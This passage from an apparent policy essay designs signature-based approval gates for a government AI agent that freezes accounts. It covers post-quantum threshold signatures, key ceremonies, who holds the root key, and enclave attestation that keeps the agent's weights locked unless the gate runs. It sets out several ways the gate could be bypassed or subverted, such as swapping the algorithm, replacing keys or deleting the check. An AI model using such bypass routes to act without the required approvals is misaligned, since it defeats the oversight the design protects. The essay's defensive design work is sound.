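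Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot fix them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they intended.

None of these statements mentions a specific algorithm. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in its detailed guidance, tells operators to remove several methods that are not approved for national security systems. But the NSA does not describe these methods as broken, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot run anything better. This suggestion is mild evidence that large RSA keys are still sound. A bank that uses Ed25519 cannot tell from this whether its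 gate is affected.

Secrecy of this kind is sensible when the attackers are criminals or foreign states, but it is more awkward when the signatures are meant to restrain a government, because the companies reported their findings to the US government first and are consulting it on what to disclose and when. In the invented country, the intelligence service might learn how to forge the commissioners' signature months before the commissioners learned they needed a new scheme. There is no sign that American agencies have misused the findings, but the approving body should have its own cryptographers and a legal right to the same warnings.

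### American deadlines

Signatures can usually move to post-quantum methods a little later than encryption, because a forger has to break a key while the gate still accepts it, whereas an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in ten years. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of 22 June 2026, reflects this difference. It requires the most important civilian federal systems to use post-quantum methods for establishing encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Vought's memorandum gives the remaining civilian systems until 2035.

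National security systems, including those used for intelligence work, follow the NSA's own timetable. New purchases must support its post-quantum suite from 1 January 2027, though *The 2027 Procurement Gate* notes exceptions, such as for products that already hold certain security validations. According to Encryption Consulting, a specialist firm, firmware signing and networking equipment should use the suite exclusively by 2030, and web services, cloud services and operating systems by 2033.

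These rules apply mainly to the agencies that would be operators. For critical infrastructure, the executive order only directs agencies to help owners plan their own move to post-quantum cryptography. A law that puts the gate at a bank would therefore need to set a deadline for the bank, or the ministry could end up using post-quantum signatures that the gate can't check.

### ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

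NIST has published two post-quantum signature standards that a gate could use. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Vought's memorandum describes it as a robust fallback that does not depend on lattices, though it signs more slowly and produces larger signatures.

| Scheme | Relies on | One signature | Three signatures |
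|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 192 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 3.3 KB | About 10 KB |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | Tens of KB | Up to about 150 KB, assuming 50 KB each |

The number 65 refers to the middle of three security levels. Most of the signature at that level is a list of 1,280 numbers of 20 bits each, or 3,200 bytes in total. Even the largest size in the table is smaller than that of most photograph files, and a thousand such approvals a year would take up 150 megabytes. Size is a real obstacle only for a gate in a chip with little memory, or for software whose designers reserved exactly 64 bytes for the signature.

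### Why several people cannot easily share an ML-DSA key

In FROST, each signer adds a random number to a multiple of the key share. The arithmetic wraps around, like hours on a clock, so every total is equally likely and reveals nothing about the share. ML-DSA also adds a random part to a secret part, but its numbers have to stay small because the gate rejects signatures with large ones. As a result, a total can reveal information about the secret part. For example, if the random part lies between −10 and 10 and the secret part between −2 and 2, a total of 12 is possible only if the secret part is 2.

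The signer therefore throws away any total above 8 or below −8 and starts again with a new random number. Every total from −8 to 8 is equally likely whatever the secret is, so the totals it keeps reveal nothing about the secret.

A second check concerns rounding. The gate must compute the same rounded numbers as the signer, but it works without part of the secret, so its unrounded values are slightly off. The signer must use the secret to confirm that the difference is too small to matter. Each attempt tests over a thousand numbers, and *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (Kao, 2026) estimates that only about 20 to 25 per cent of attempts succeed.

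A single device can run the checks itself and try again if one fails, but commissioners who share a key cannot, because none of them knows the secret that the second check needs. Kao notes that publishing the value to be checked would leak enough to recover the key, so their devices must compute the result of the check jointly from their shares. This takes several exchanges of messages, and then they usually have to start over.

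### The proposals of 2026

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) shows how to skip the joint rounding check. Suppose the secret can shift a number by at most 0.2 before the gate rounds it to a whole number. A value of 4.1 will round to 4 whatever the secret is, but 4.4 might become 4.6 and round to 5. The devices can discard values like 4.4 before they know the message and without using the secret. At the middle security level, about 32 per cent of random choices are safe, so the devices need about three tries to prepare one.

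Because the check also hid the secret, the shortcut makes each TALUS signature leak a little information about it, and the commissioners must create a new key after about 16,000 signatures. They would reach that limit in 16 years at 1,000 freezes a year, but in less than six months at 100 a day. Even below the limit, the safety margin depends partly on a model of how much information leaks. Without the model, the security that Kao and Chang can prove falls well short of the usual target.

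Kao's earlier scheme creates the random part with the same kind of sharing as the key. A trusted dealer has to hand out the key shares, which is a serious drawback when the ministry would be the obvious dealer. In one version, designed for human approval, two servers do the joint checking, and the signers' devices may answer within a window of, say, five minutes.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, supports up to six signers, each exchanging at most 1 MB on average. Descriptions of its speed differ, with Kao and Chang counting three rounds of messages per attempt and Kao counting six. In the table, an enclave is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

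| Scheme | Signers | Rounds | Must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALUS with enclave | Any number | 1 | The enclave |
| TALUS without enclave | Any number | 2 | A majority of the signers |
| Shamir nonce scheme with enclave | Tested up to 32 of 45 | 3 | The enclave and the dealer |
| Shamir nonce scheme, fully distributed | Tested up to 32 of 45 | 5 | The dealer |
| Shamir nonce scheme with two servers | Tested up to 32 of 45 | 2 | One of the two servers, and the dealer |
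| USENIX Security scheme | Up to 6 | 3 or 6 per attempt | No enclave, dealer or honest majority |

All of these schemes produce signatures that ordinary ML-DSA software accepts, so the bank would not need a special gate. For five commissioners, the USENIX Security scheme looks like the best match because it needs neither special hardware nor a dealer. TALUS without an enclave is also reasonable. If three of five must sign, assuming an honest majority adds no risk, because three dishonest commissioners could approve anything anyway. Computing time hardly matters, since Kao's versions take between 6 and 22 milliseconds for three signers out of five.

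None of these schemes has official backing yet. NIST finished the third and last round of previews for its Threshold Call in October 2026. Entries for ML-DSA include Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, and two others, Haystack and TALH, are threshold schemes for hash-based signatures. Patents may apply to Mithril and TALUS, according to their teams. NIST has yet to confirm when full packages are due. The process leads to a report on the schemes' strengths and weaknesses, which Brandão and Peralta say may include recommendations for next steps. A ministry that wants a standard for threshold ML-DSA could wait for years.

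### Anthropic's lattice papers

In late November 2026 Anthropic published papers that weaken the theory behind ML-DSA. The papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. The main result is a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which ML-DSA uses. These lattices have a repeating pattern that makes computation faster.

The new algorithm's advantage appears as *n*, the size of each block in the pattern, grows. An attack that takes 2^*n* steps needs 2^256 steps when *n* is 256 and 2^512 when *n* is 512. If the number of steps is instead *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, it rises only from 2^64 to 2^81. The new algorithm grows in this slower way, but its exponent also contains a factor that rises with the number of blocks, so it needs far more steps than 2^64 or 2^81 at these sizes.

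ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and adds blocks to become stronger, which leaves the attack little to exploit. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers who saw the results early, estimates that breaking even the weakest version would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises anyone already using ML-DSA to change nothing for now, and NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

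The long-term outlook is less reassuring, which matters for an approval mechanism that should last decades. The review group expects the attack to improve in the near future and cannot say whether it will work against the key sizes used in practice. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had already done most of the work on an analysis of HAWK, another lattice signature scheme that NIST is considering. Because AI is speeding up this kind of research, the absence of attacks over the past decade is weaker evidence than it used to be that none will appear in the next.

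The review group recommends the highest security level an application can support, and hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. An approval gate for freeze orders can easily support both.

### A separate signature from each commissioner

The simplest post-quantum quorum uses no shared key. Each commissioner signs with their own ML-DSA key, and the gate counts the signatures, as it could with Ed25519. The retries happen inside one device, where they are harmless. The drawback is size, which the table above lists as 10 KB.

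TALUS also requires a new public key after a fixed number of signatures, so it loses part of the main advantage of a shared key, which is that the public key stays the same. For a gate at a bank, the case for separate signatures is therefore stronger with ML-DSA than it was with FROST.

A breakthrough against lattice-based cryptography would expose all five ML-DSA keys. Each commissioner could therefore sign every order twice, with ML-DSA and with SLH-DSA. The gate would have to require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, a forger could use whichever scheme had broken. If each scheme had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.01 per cent.

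Vought's memorandum describes hybrids that pair an old scheme with a post-quantum one and warns that they are complex and resource-intensive. Putting two signatures on one order is among the simpler kinds, but it gives a genuine approval two ways to fail. An American intelligence system could not use this particular pair, because the NSA does not approve SLH-DSA for national security systems and requires ML-DSA at its highest security level for general use. The NSA is therefore choosing the signature schemes for controls that might one day restrain it, although the schemes on its list come from NIST's public standards.

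### Who may change the algorithm?

A gate that can never change its signature algorithm will eventually accept forged approvals. The NSA warns that a signature check built into firmware or a chip may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that replacing the hardware may be the only fix. It advises buying equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future schemes.

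The usual remedy is cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms with little disruption. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to name the algorithm in a configuration file so that administrators can change it on a running service without new software. This is good practice for a tax website, but in a gate run by the ministry, an administrator could switch the check to a broken scheme or to one for which the ministry holds the key. The gate would still appear to verify signatures normally.

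The gate needs a second signature scheme from the first day, with its own keys, used only to approve changes to the gate itself. The law could treat a change of algorithm as a designated task that needs the commissioners' signatures, but if the change is needed because someone has broken ML-DSA, that person can also forge the ML-DSA signatures approving it.

Hash-based signatures suit this job. The NSA already allows two older ones, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware, and cryptographers have studied both for a long time. Each key can sign only a limited number of messages, and the signing device must never use the same part of the key twice. These limits would be inconvenient for daily freezes but hardly matter for a change made every few years.

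At the bank, a change might go like this:

1. The commissioners draft an order that names the new algorithm, the new public keys, the starting date and the hash of the new gate software.
2. At least four of the five sign it with their hash-based keys.
3. The bank publishes the order and waits 30 days, so that its own engineers and outside experts can examine the software.
4. For the next three months the gate requires both the old and the new signatures on every freeze.
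5. The gate then drops the old algorithm and refuses any instruction to restore it.

Thirty days is too long if forgeries are already arriving, so removing an algorithm should be quicker than adding one. Removing one can only make the gate refuse more orders, so two commissioners might be enough to suspend ML-DSA within the hour. However, freezes would then stop until a replacement was ready, and a commissioner who wanted to obstruct the ministry could abuse the power.

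These rules bind only people who use the gate's own update process. The bank's software supplier could still ship a version that ignores them, and whoever holds the root key, which decides which other keys the gate accepts, could replace the commissioners' keys without changing the algorithm. A genuine scare would make either easier. After an announcement like that of 2 December, a ministry could tell the banks that their gates were unsafe and that they must install the ministry's replacement over the weekend. With no algorithm named, the banks could not check whether this was true.

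## Who holds the keys and how they can be lost or stolen

A strong signature scheme does not help if someone copies the private key from a badly guarded device, or if the owner loses the key. The commissioners therefore need a custodian, an organisation that looks after their signing devices and the rooms, records and staff around them.

The custodian has to protect the root key as well as the commissioners' signing keys. The custodian uses the root key to set which signing keys the gate accepts, and needs it only when the list of commissioners or their devices changes.

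### How the internet guards its root key

The best public model is the root key of the domain name system, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. Since 2010 its top level has carried signatures that let computers detect forged entries. Verisign, an American company, holds the working keys that sign the entries. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the directory, controls the root key, which signs Verisign's working keys. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023) describes four signing ceremonies a year, alternating between a site in Virginia and one in California.

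The root key is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without revealing it. Someone who gets access to the module can misuse it for as long as the access lasts, but can't take the key away. A typical ceremony goes like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it will need for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
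2. On the day, two employees each open a safe. One safe holds the modules and the other holds the smart cards that activate them, as IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains. (IANA is the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies.)
3. At least three outside volunteers, called cryptographic officers, open their deposit boxes inside the second safe and take out their cards. Schlyter (2010), in *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies*, specifies that each box needs both the officer's own key and one held by the ceremony administrator.
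4. With three of the seven cards, the module signs Verisign's file.
5. The officers tell the wider technical community whether the ceremony went properly.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the three officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. Their independence matters because ICANN's staff control the building and the safes. The staff could drill open the deposit boxes, but the officers would see the damage at the next ceremony. The officers have keys to the boxes but cannot enter the building alone.

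A ceremony takes at least seven people (an administrator, an internal witness, two people for the safes and three officers), plus auditors and guests. IANA broadcasts it live, publishes the script, logs and photographs, and keeps the next day free in case the ceremony can't go ahead.

### The life of a commissioner's key

The commissioners could hold a ceremony whenever someone creates a key, though not for every freeze. A new commissioner's device would generate the key pair in front of an auditor and a representative of the bank. The commissioner would read out the hash of the public key from the device's display, and the bank's representative would check that it matches the key the bank had received. This would stop the ministry's agent from registering its own key in the commissioner's name, the attack that Breckenridge and colleagues warn about. The witnesses can't see inside the chip,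 so they would still have to trust that the manufacturer hadn't made the keys predictable.

The custodian has to decide whether devices in daily use may leave its premises. British commissioners often travel to secure sites to read applications. The Stack notes that this travel became a problem at the start of the Covid pandemic, when all but one of them were over 70. If the gate requires three signatures, one stolen device is not enough to approve a freeze, so the commissioners could reasonably carry their devices as long as each device also requires a PIN.

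A commissioner's signing key does not need a backup. If one commissioner loses the device, the other four can approve freezes while the custodian registers a new one, and a backup would only give thieves another copy to steal. The root key does need backups because replacing it means changing every bank's gate. ICANN keeps its root key at both sites, and seven other volunteers hold shares for recovering it in a disaster.

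Officers and commissioners also leave their posts. In February 2025, IANA replaced two of the California site's officers during a ceremony (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, 2025). The root key did not have to change, because the officers only help to activate the module. When a commissioner leaves, the custodian uses the root key to sign a new list of public keys for the banks. Each list needs a number, and the gate must refuse any list numbered lower than its current one. Otherwise the ministry could obtain a retired commissioner's device and resend an old list on which the device's key was still valid.

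The custodian should then destroy the old device in front of witnesses. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists the destruction of two modules on the agenda for a ceremony scheduled for August 2026. Witnesses cannot confirm that nobody copied the key earlier, so removing the public key from the list is more important than destroying the device. The custodian should still archive that public key, because a court may need it to check an old approval years later.

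### An election that nobody could count

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly body for cryptographers, held an online election for seven posts. It split the key needed to decrypt the result among three trustees and required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee lost his part. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the IACR's announcement, which calls the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and says that recovering the result is technically impossible.

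The association cancelled the election after a month of voting and started again. This time, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One suggested requiring three of five trustees, which would have kept the original protection against collusion and allowed for two lost keys.

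Even people who are highly qualified to look after a key can lose it, so a commissioner will probably lose one sooner or later. The custodian could have each commissioner sign a harmless test message every week, to detect a lost key before a genuine request arrives.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, Chinese government hackers read the email of senior American officials using a Microsoft signing key they had stolen. The key let them forge the tokens that prove to a mail server that a user has logged in. TechTarget reports that the attack affected 22 organisations. The key dated from 2016 and gave access to consumer and business accounts, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the US State Department, which detected it on 15 June.

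The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Even a large technology company failed to protect a key that could open government mailboxes, so a small commissioners' office should expect to do no better without help.

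Three inexpensive rules would limit the damage from a similar theft. Signing keys should expire after a year or two, so that a thief can't use a seven-year-old one. A key for freezing accounts should not also be valid for approving wiretaps. Every evening, the bank should send the custodian a list of the approvals its gate has accepted. If the list includes one that no commissioner remembers signing and no device recorded, someone has probably stolen the keys. The custodian would find out within a day, but only after the account had been frozen.

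### Two key holders with the same boss

The American Clipper plan of the 1990s was flawed in a different way, because both key holders belonged to the executive branch. The government wanted phone makers to use an encryption chip whose key it could recover for a lawful wiretap. It planned to split each chip's key between two escrow agents, organisations that store keys for others, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. The agents were NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. The FBI, which would request the keys, was also in the executive branch. Splitting the key gave some protection against a corrupt clerk at either agency, but much less against a president who wanted both halves. The government eventually abandoned the plan.

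### What independence takes in practice

A custodian can be independent by statute and still rely on the ministry for everything it needs. If the ministry owns the building, its guards can let someone into the room where the devices are stored. If it employs the staff, they depend on it for promotion. A maintenance company that works for both organisations may favour the larger customer. If the ministry sets the budget, it can punish the custodian for refusing requests without mentioning the refusals. If it runs the network, it can read drafts or delay requests.

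IPCO and the office of Canada's Intelligence Commissioner are two plausible models for a custodian. The Canadian commissioner reviews whether ministers' reasons for authorising certain intelligence and cybersecurity activities are reasonable. Canadian law is close to the rule a gate would enforce, because an authorisation is valid only once the commissioner approves it, as the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) explains.

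| | IPCO | Canada's Intelligence Commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 13 commissioners, 80 days a year each | One commissioner |
| Staff | About 150 | 5.5 full-time equivalents |
| Spending, 2024–25 | £15.3 million | C$2.06 million |
| Decisions by commissioners, 2024 | About 7,200 | 13 |
| Legal employer of the staff | The Home Office | The office itself |
| Support | Staff, premises and equipment from the Home Secretary; some IT from other public authorities | Internal services from other departments, under agreements |

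IPCO is large enough to do the job. It has lawyers, inspectors and a panel of outside technology experts, and senior judges help appoint its commissioners. But the Home Secretary, whose warrants the commissioners review, must by law provide the staff, premises and equipment that he or she "considers necessary". The *Privacy Information Notice* confirms that the Home Office is the legal employer of IPCO's staff.

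The Home Secretary cut IPCO's allocation for 2025/26 by about 4 per cent, to £15.31 million. IPCO responded partly by spreading an upgrade of its warrant system over a longer period. There is no suggestion that the cut was a punishment, but a custodian of signing keys could have a security upgrade delayed or lost in the same way. IPCO also wants to integrate its warrant system with other government systems as part of a shared process. That would avoid duplicated work, but the signing devices and their displays would have to stay outside the shared systems.

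The Canadian office has the advantage of employing its own people, but a ceremony on ICANN's model would need more people than the whole office employs. The office had planned for more than ten posts in 2024–25 but filled about half, and it says skilled staff are hard to recruit and keep. It also has only one commissioner, so it has no quorum. It could approve a dozen rare, serious actions a year, perhaps with outside volunteers at its ceremonies, but it couldn't approve freezes every day.

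Even IPCO might struggle with the volume. Its commissioners now make about seven decisions each day they work. At that rate, three signatures on each of 1,000 freezes would take about 430 days of commissioners' time a year. Five commissioners working 80 days each would provide only 400 days, and IPCO's commissioners already have other work.

Neither office is ready to hold the keys. IPCO is the better starting point, but parliament would have to let it employ its own staff, set its budget for several years at a time, and pay for a signing room and network that no ministry runs. ICANN's example suggests that complete separation is unnecessary. The affiliate that operates the root key uses ICANN's buildings and staff, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), and the outside officers provide much of the independence. A commissioners' office that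 had to share a government building could likewise give the means of activating its root key to people from universities, courts and the bar.

### Why the root key matters most

Someone who steals one commissioner's key still needs two more to freeze an account, but someone who controls the root key needs none of them. They can generate five new key pairs, sign a list naming these as the commissioners' keys, and send the list to the bank. The gate will then accept freezes signed with the new keys and reject the real commissioners' signatures.

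No higher key exists to check the root key. It is a trust anchor, which IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2024) defines as an authority "for which trust is assumed and not derived". The bank installs the public half of the root key when it sets up the gate, and from then on the gate accepts anything signed with the private half. Parliament therefore has to decide who controls the root key.

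| Who controls the root key | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry | It can fix problems quickly | It can register its own keys as the commissioners' and approve its own freezes |
| The commissioners' office | It has the equipment and knows who holds office | It could refuse to register new appointees or keep former ones on the list |
| A parliamentary committee | Its members are answerable to parliament | The governing party may control it, and it stops work for elections |
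| Any two of the commissioners' office, the committee and the highest court | No single institution can misuse the key or block a change | Two institutions could collude, and changes take longer |

The ministry is the worst choice to hold the key, because the approval requirement exists to restrain it. Engineers might still give the ministry the key by default, since the organisation that pays for a system usually sets it up.

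The procedure for changing the signature algorithm relied on four of the five commissioners. Letting them control the list of keys as well would protect it from the ministry, but they could then refuse to register a new commissioner appointed by parliament. Giving control to a parliamentary committee would avoid that problem. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies under its own statute, is a possible model. But the previous committee sat only until May 2024, shortly before a general election, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). A commissioner who lost a device while no committee was sitting could not register a new one.

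The combination is the best of the four. A government with a majority on the committee would still need the court or the commissioners to change the list. Requiring all three institutions would protect better against collusion, but it would repeat the IACR's mistake, since one lost key could make the list impossible to change. The court and committee would each need their own modules and ceremonies, though they would use them for only a few changes a year. As with a new algorithm, the bank should publish additions to the list and wait before using them, so that the real commissioners can object to an impostor.

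### Asking strangers for a signature

All these key holders are public institutions, and a determined government might pressure every one of them. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes a scheme for police to unlock a seized phone that requires the participation of ordinary citizens as well as public institutions, so no authority can unlock the phone alone.

Each phone regularly adds a fresh public key to a published list. A group of custodians, such as courts, civil rights organisations and universities, maintains the list. The custodians also share a key that protects the owners' identities. A locked phone secretly picks a random set of other phones, say 18, as its delegates. To unlock it, the police go through these steps:

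1. They connect to the locked phone, which gives them an encrypted message containing its choice of delegates and a random number.
2. They ask the custodians to decrypt the message and identify the 18 phones. The custodians can refuse, for instance if there is no warrant.
3. They find at least 12 of the phones in person and get each one to sign the random number. The owners do not have to unlock their phones, and do not learn whose phone the police want to open.
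4. They give the signatures to the locked phone, which checks them and releases its passcode.

The owners' role is to make each search laborious and visible. Unlike jurors, they aren't asked whether the search is justified. A police force that unlocked thousands of phones would have to visit tens of thousands of people, who would talk about it.

An attacker who already controlled some phones could skip some visits. If the attacker controlled 15 per cent of all phones, the chance of controlling at least 12 of 18 random delegates would be less than one in a million. At 35 per cent, the chance would still be under 1 per cent. These figures assume that the phones' selection of delegates is not rigged and that their security chips have no flaws.

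The scheme also has a root key, which the phone manufacturer uses to sign the custodians' public keys. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler assume that the manufacturer will not sabotage the system. They also suggest that if a phone is in use but fails to update for perhaps six months, the custodians alone should be able to unlock it. Politically, they worry most that irritated citizens might call for the visits to end, and that a government would then drop the delegates but keep the power to unlock phones. They offer the scheme as a starting point for debate, consider it unsuitable for authoritarian states, and oppose laws that would require such access.

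Collecting signatures from 12 random citizens' phones for each of the ministry's freezes would be impractical, because a thousand freezes a year would mean 12,000 visits. The signatures suit the root key better, because the list of commissioners rarely changes. If each new list also needed them, a government would find it very hard to replace the commissioners' keys in secret, even with the help of two institutions. The gate would have to choose the citizens itself, from a list that the ministry could not fill with its own phones.

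### A veto for unelected officials

Unlike a minister, the commissioners do not answer to parliament or the voters, so critics can object that the gate gives unelected officials a veto over an elected government, and that this veto is harder to override than an ordinary legal ruling.

The usual reply is that the commissioners can only withhold a signature. They can't freeze an account themselves, choose the ministry's targets or spend its money. The ministry can appeal against a refusal, as British ministers can when a commissioner rejects a warrant. There is also little sign of obstruction in Britain, where the commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024, fewer than one in 500. They asked for clarification on another 93, most of which then met the test.

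This reply is partly right, but an appeal takes time. Canada's commissioner has 30 days to decide, while Novak can empty his account in an afternoon. A commissioner who doesn't answer blocks the action as effectively as one who refuses, and leaves the ministry with no decision to appeal. The law could set a deadline of a few hours and treat silence as a refusal, so that the ministry could go straight to the appeal judges. A willing commissioner can move quickly. In 2024–25, Canada's commissioner immediately approved cybersecurity help for organisations outside the federal government and gave his written reasons later.

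Winning an appeal is not enough to freeze an account, because the gate checks only for signatures. If the court orders the commissioners to sign and they still refuse, the account stays open. The court therefore needs its own signing keys, which create another way to approve a freeze. If one appeal judge could sign alone, a thief or a minister would target that judge, so approval on appeal should require as many signatures as ordinary approval.

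Appeals also favor the ministry, which can challenge a refusal before anything happens, while Novak can challenge an approval only after his rent payment has failed. Because each appeal concerns a single case, it may not reveal a pattern. For example, commissioners could influence politics without ordering anything if they found small faults only in the files on one party's donors.

The hardest case is an honest disagreement between the commissioners and the elected government. Suppose three of the five commissioners conclude that freezing an account before any criminal charge is almost always disproportionate. They give careful reasons, which the appeal judges find lawful, and the ministry's programme largely stops, although voters have just elected a government that promised to expand it. Parliament can rewrite the test in the statute, but the same commissioners will interpret the new wording.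 It can replace them when their terms end, but if it could dismiss them sooner for their decisions, a government with a majority could also dismiss commissioners who had refused to let it freeze its opponents' accounts.

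## Whether the government can remove a lock on its own machines

A government that can't replace the commissioners might try to remove the gate. The central objection to the whole design is that nothing could stop it:

1. The ministry owns the machines that run the agent and the gate.
2. The owner of a machine can change what it runs.
3. A signature check on those machines therefore binds the ministry only while the ministry chooses to keep it.

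The argument also depends on the ministry's machines containing everything the task requires. If they don't, the ministry can delete the check and still be unable to carry out the task.

The objection doesn't apply to a gate at the bank, because the accounts are on the bank's computers. A ministry that rents its machines also depends on their owner. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers or limit their access to chips, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to control AI through its hardware. They can't do this to machines in a customer's own building.

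Encryption can create the same dependence inside the ministry. Suppose the ministry owns the server, but its disks hold only an encrypted copy of the model, and an outside custodian has the key. The ministry's engineers could rewrite every program on the server and still not be able to run the model.

A ministry can remove the lock if it has the model, the data and the software in readable form on its own servers. This is the default for an agent that searches the ministry's own travel records. An engineer with administrator rights could delete the approval check in an afternoon, and only the law and the engineer's conscience would prevent it.

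### How a chip can report what it is running

For encryption to help, the custodian must release the key only to machines with a working gate. Three features of modern chips make this possible, at least in principle.

Secure boot controls which software can start. The manufacturer builds a key into the chip. When the machine is turned on, the chip uses this key to check the signature on the first small program, which then checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered any of them, the check fails and the machine does not start. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, checks its own internal software this way, according to Ansari. But secure boot stops only people who can't sign software. If the machine accepts programs signed by the ministry's IT department, the department can sign a version without the gate.

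Attestation lets an outsider check which software has started. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft NIST report (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes the process. The chip's protected environment collects hashes of the programs it has loaded, puts them in a report and signs the report with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the ministry has changed the gate, the machine will still run, but the verifier will detect the change because the hashes won't match.

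Confidential computing protects software and data while they are in use. The chip keeps them in an enclave, a region of memory that it encrypts and that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read. Without an enclave, an administrator could wait for the server to decrypt the model and then copy it from memory.

### Model weights that only an approved gate can unlock

Bartock and colleagues combine attestation and an enclave in a working example, in which an encrypted model analyses sample health data on a rented Microsoft server. The purpose is to hide the model and the data from the cloud company. With a custodian in charge of the key, much the same steps could restrain the ministry:

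1. The developer gives the model to the custodian, which encrypts the weights and sends the ministry only the encrypted copy.
2. The ministry's server starts an enclave that contains the gate and the software for running the model. The enclave creates a new key pair.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes of this software and the enclave's public key.
4. The verifier checks that the report comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match an approved version. If so, it issues a signed token.
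5. The server sends the token to the custodian, which applies its own rules, encrypts the model's key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave decrypts the key and then the weights. From then on, the model can act only through the gate.

If the ministry installs software without the gate, the hashes in step 4 no longer match and the weights stay unreadable. The objection's second premise is still true, since the owner has changed what the machine runs, but the machine no longer has a usable model.

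The custodian takes part only when a server starts, so it doesn't delay individual freezes, which still need the commissioners' signatures. In the NIST example, two separate services each apply their own rules before they release a key. The commissioners' office could run one and the highest court the other, so that neither could unlock the model for the ministry without the other.

The same method can protect data. The custodian could encrypt the travel records and release the key only to an enclave that contains the gate. The enclave would then search for a person only after the commissioners had signed. But nobody can restore this protection to a record once an official has read and copied it.

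A gate inside an enclave controls only what enters and leaves the enclave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a chip cannot detect what people do with its results. If the agent is allowed to write a report that recommends freezing an account, a clerk can read the report and enter the command by hand, though the clerk might also object. With a search of travel records, revealing the answer does the harm, so the independent authority has to sign its approval before the search runs.

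The design also depends on careful administration. Every security update changes the hash, so the custodian would have to examine new versions several times a year. Whoever controls the list of approved hashes can approve a gate that checks nothing. The model also has to be encrypted before the ministry first uses it, because if the ministry has run an unencrypted trial version, it may have kept a copy.

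Model size is another difficulty, because large models run on many chips at once. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had said that a later generation would.

Governments are already interested in the technology for their own protection. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by the arms company Northrop Grumman, that checks that the environment is safe before letting an Nvidia chip process critical information. The stated aim is to keep out unauthorised users, so the prototype does not restrain the department itself.

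### Whom parliament has to trust

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that attestation shifts trust without removing the need for it, because someone now has to rely on the chip maker's word and the verifier's independence. The ministry's system requires trust in more than these two things.

| Party | What it could do | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Vouch for a chip that signs false reports | Outside laboratories take sample chips apart |
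| Verifier | Accept software without the gate | The custodian runs the verifier, or a second one |
| Custodian | Release the key to any machine, or to none | Several institutions share the key |
| Authors of the gate | Leave a hidden weakness | Outsiders can read and test the code |
| Owner of the building | Tamper with the machines | Seals, cameras and inspections |

In the NIST example, Intel has two of these roles, because it makes the processor and runs the verification service. A parliament should give these roles to separate organizations. It should also consider which government the chip maker answers to. A small country's ministry probably can't persuade Intel to vouch for a false report, but the American government might be able to.

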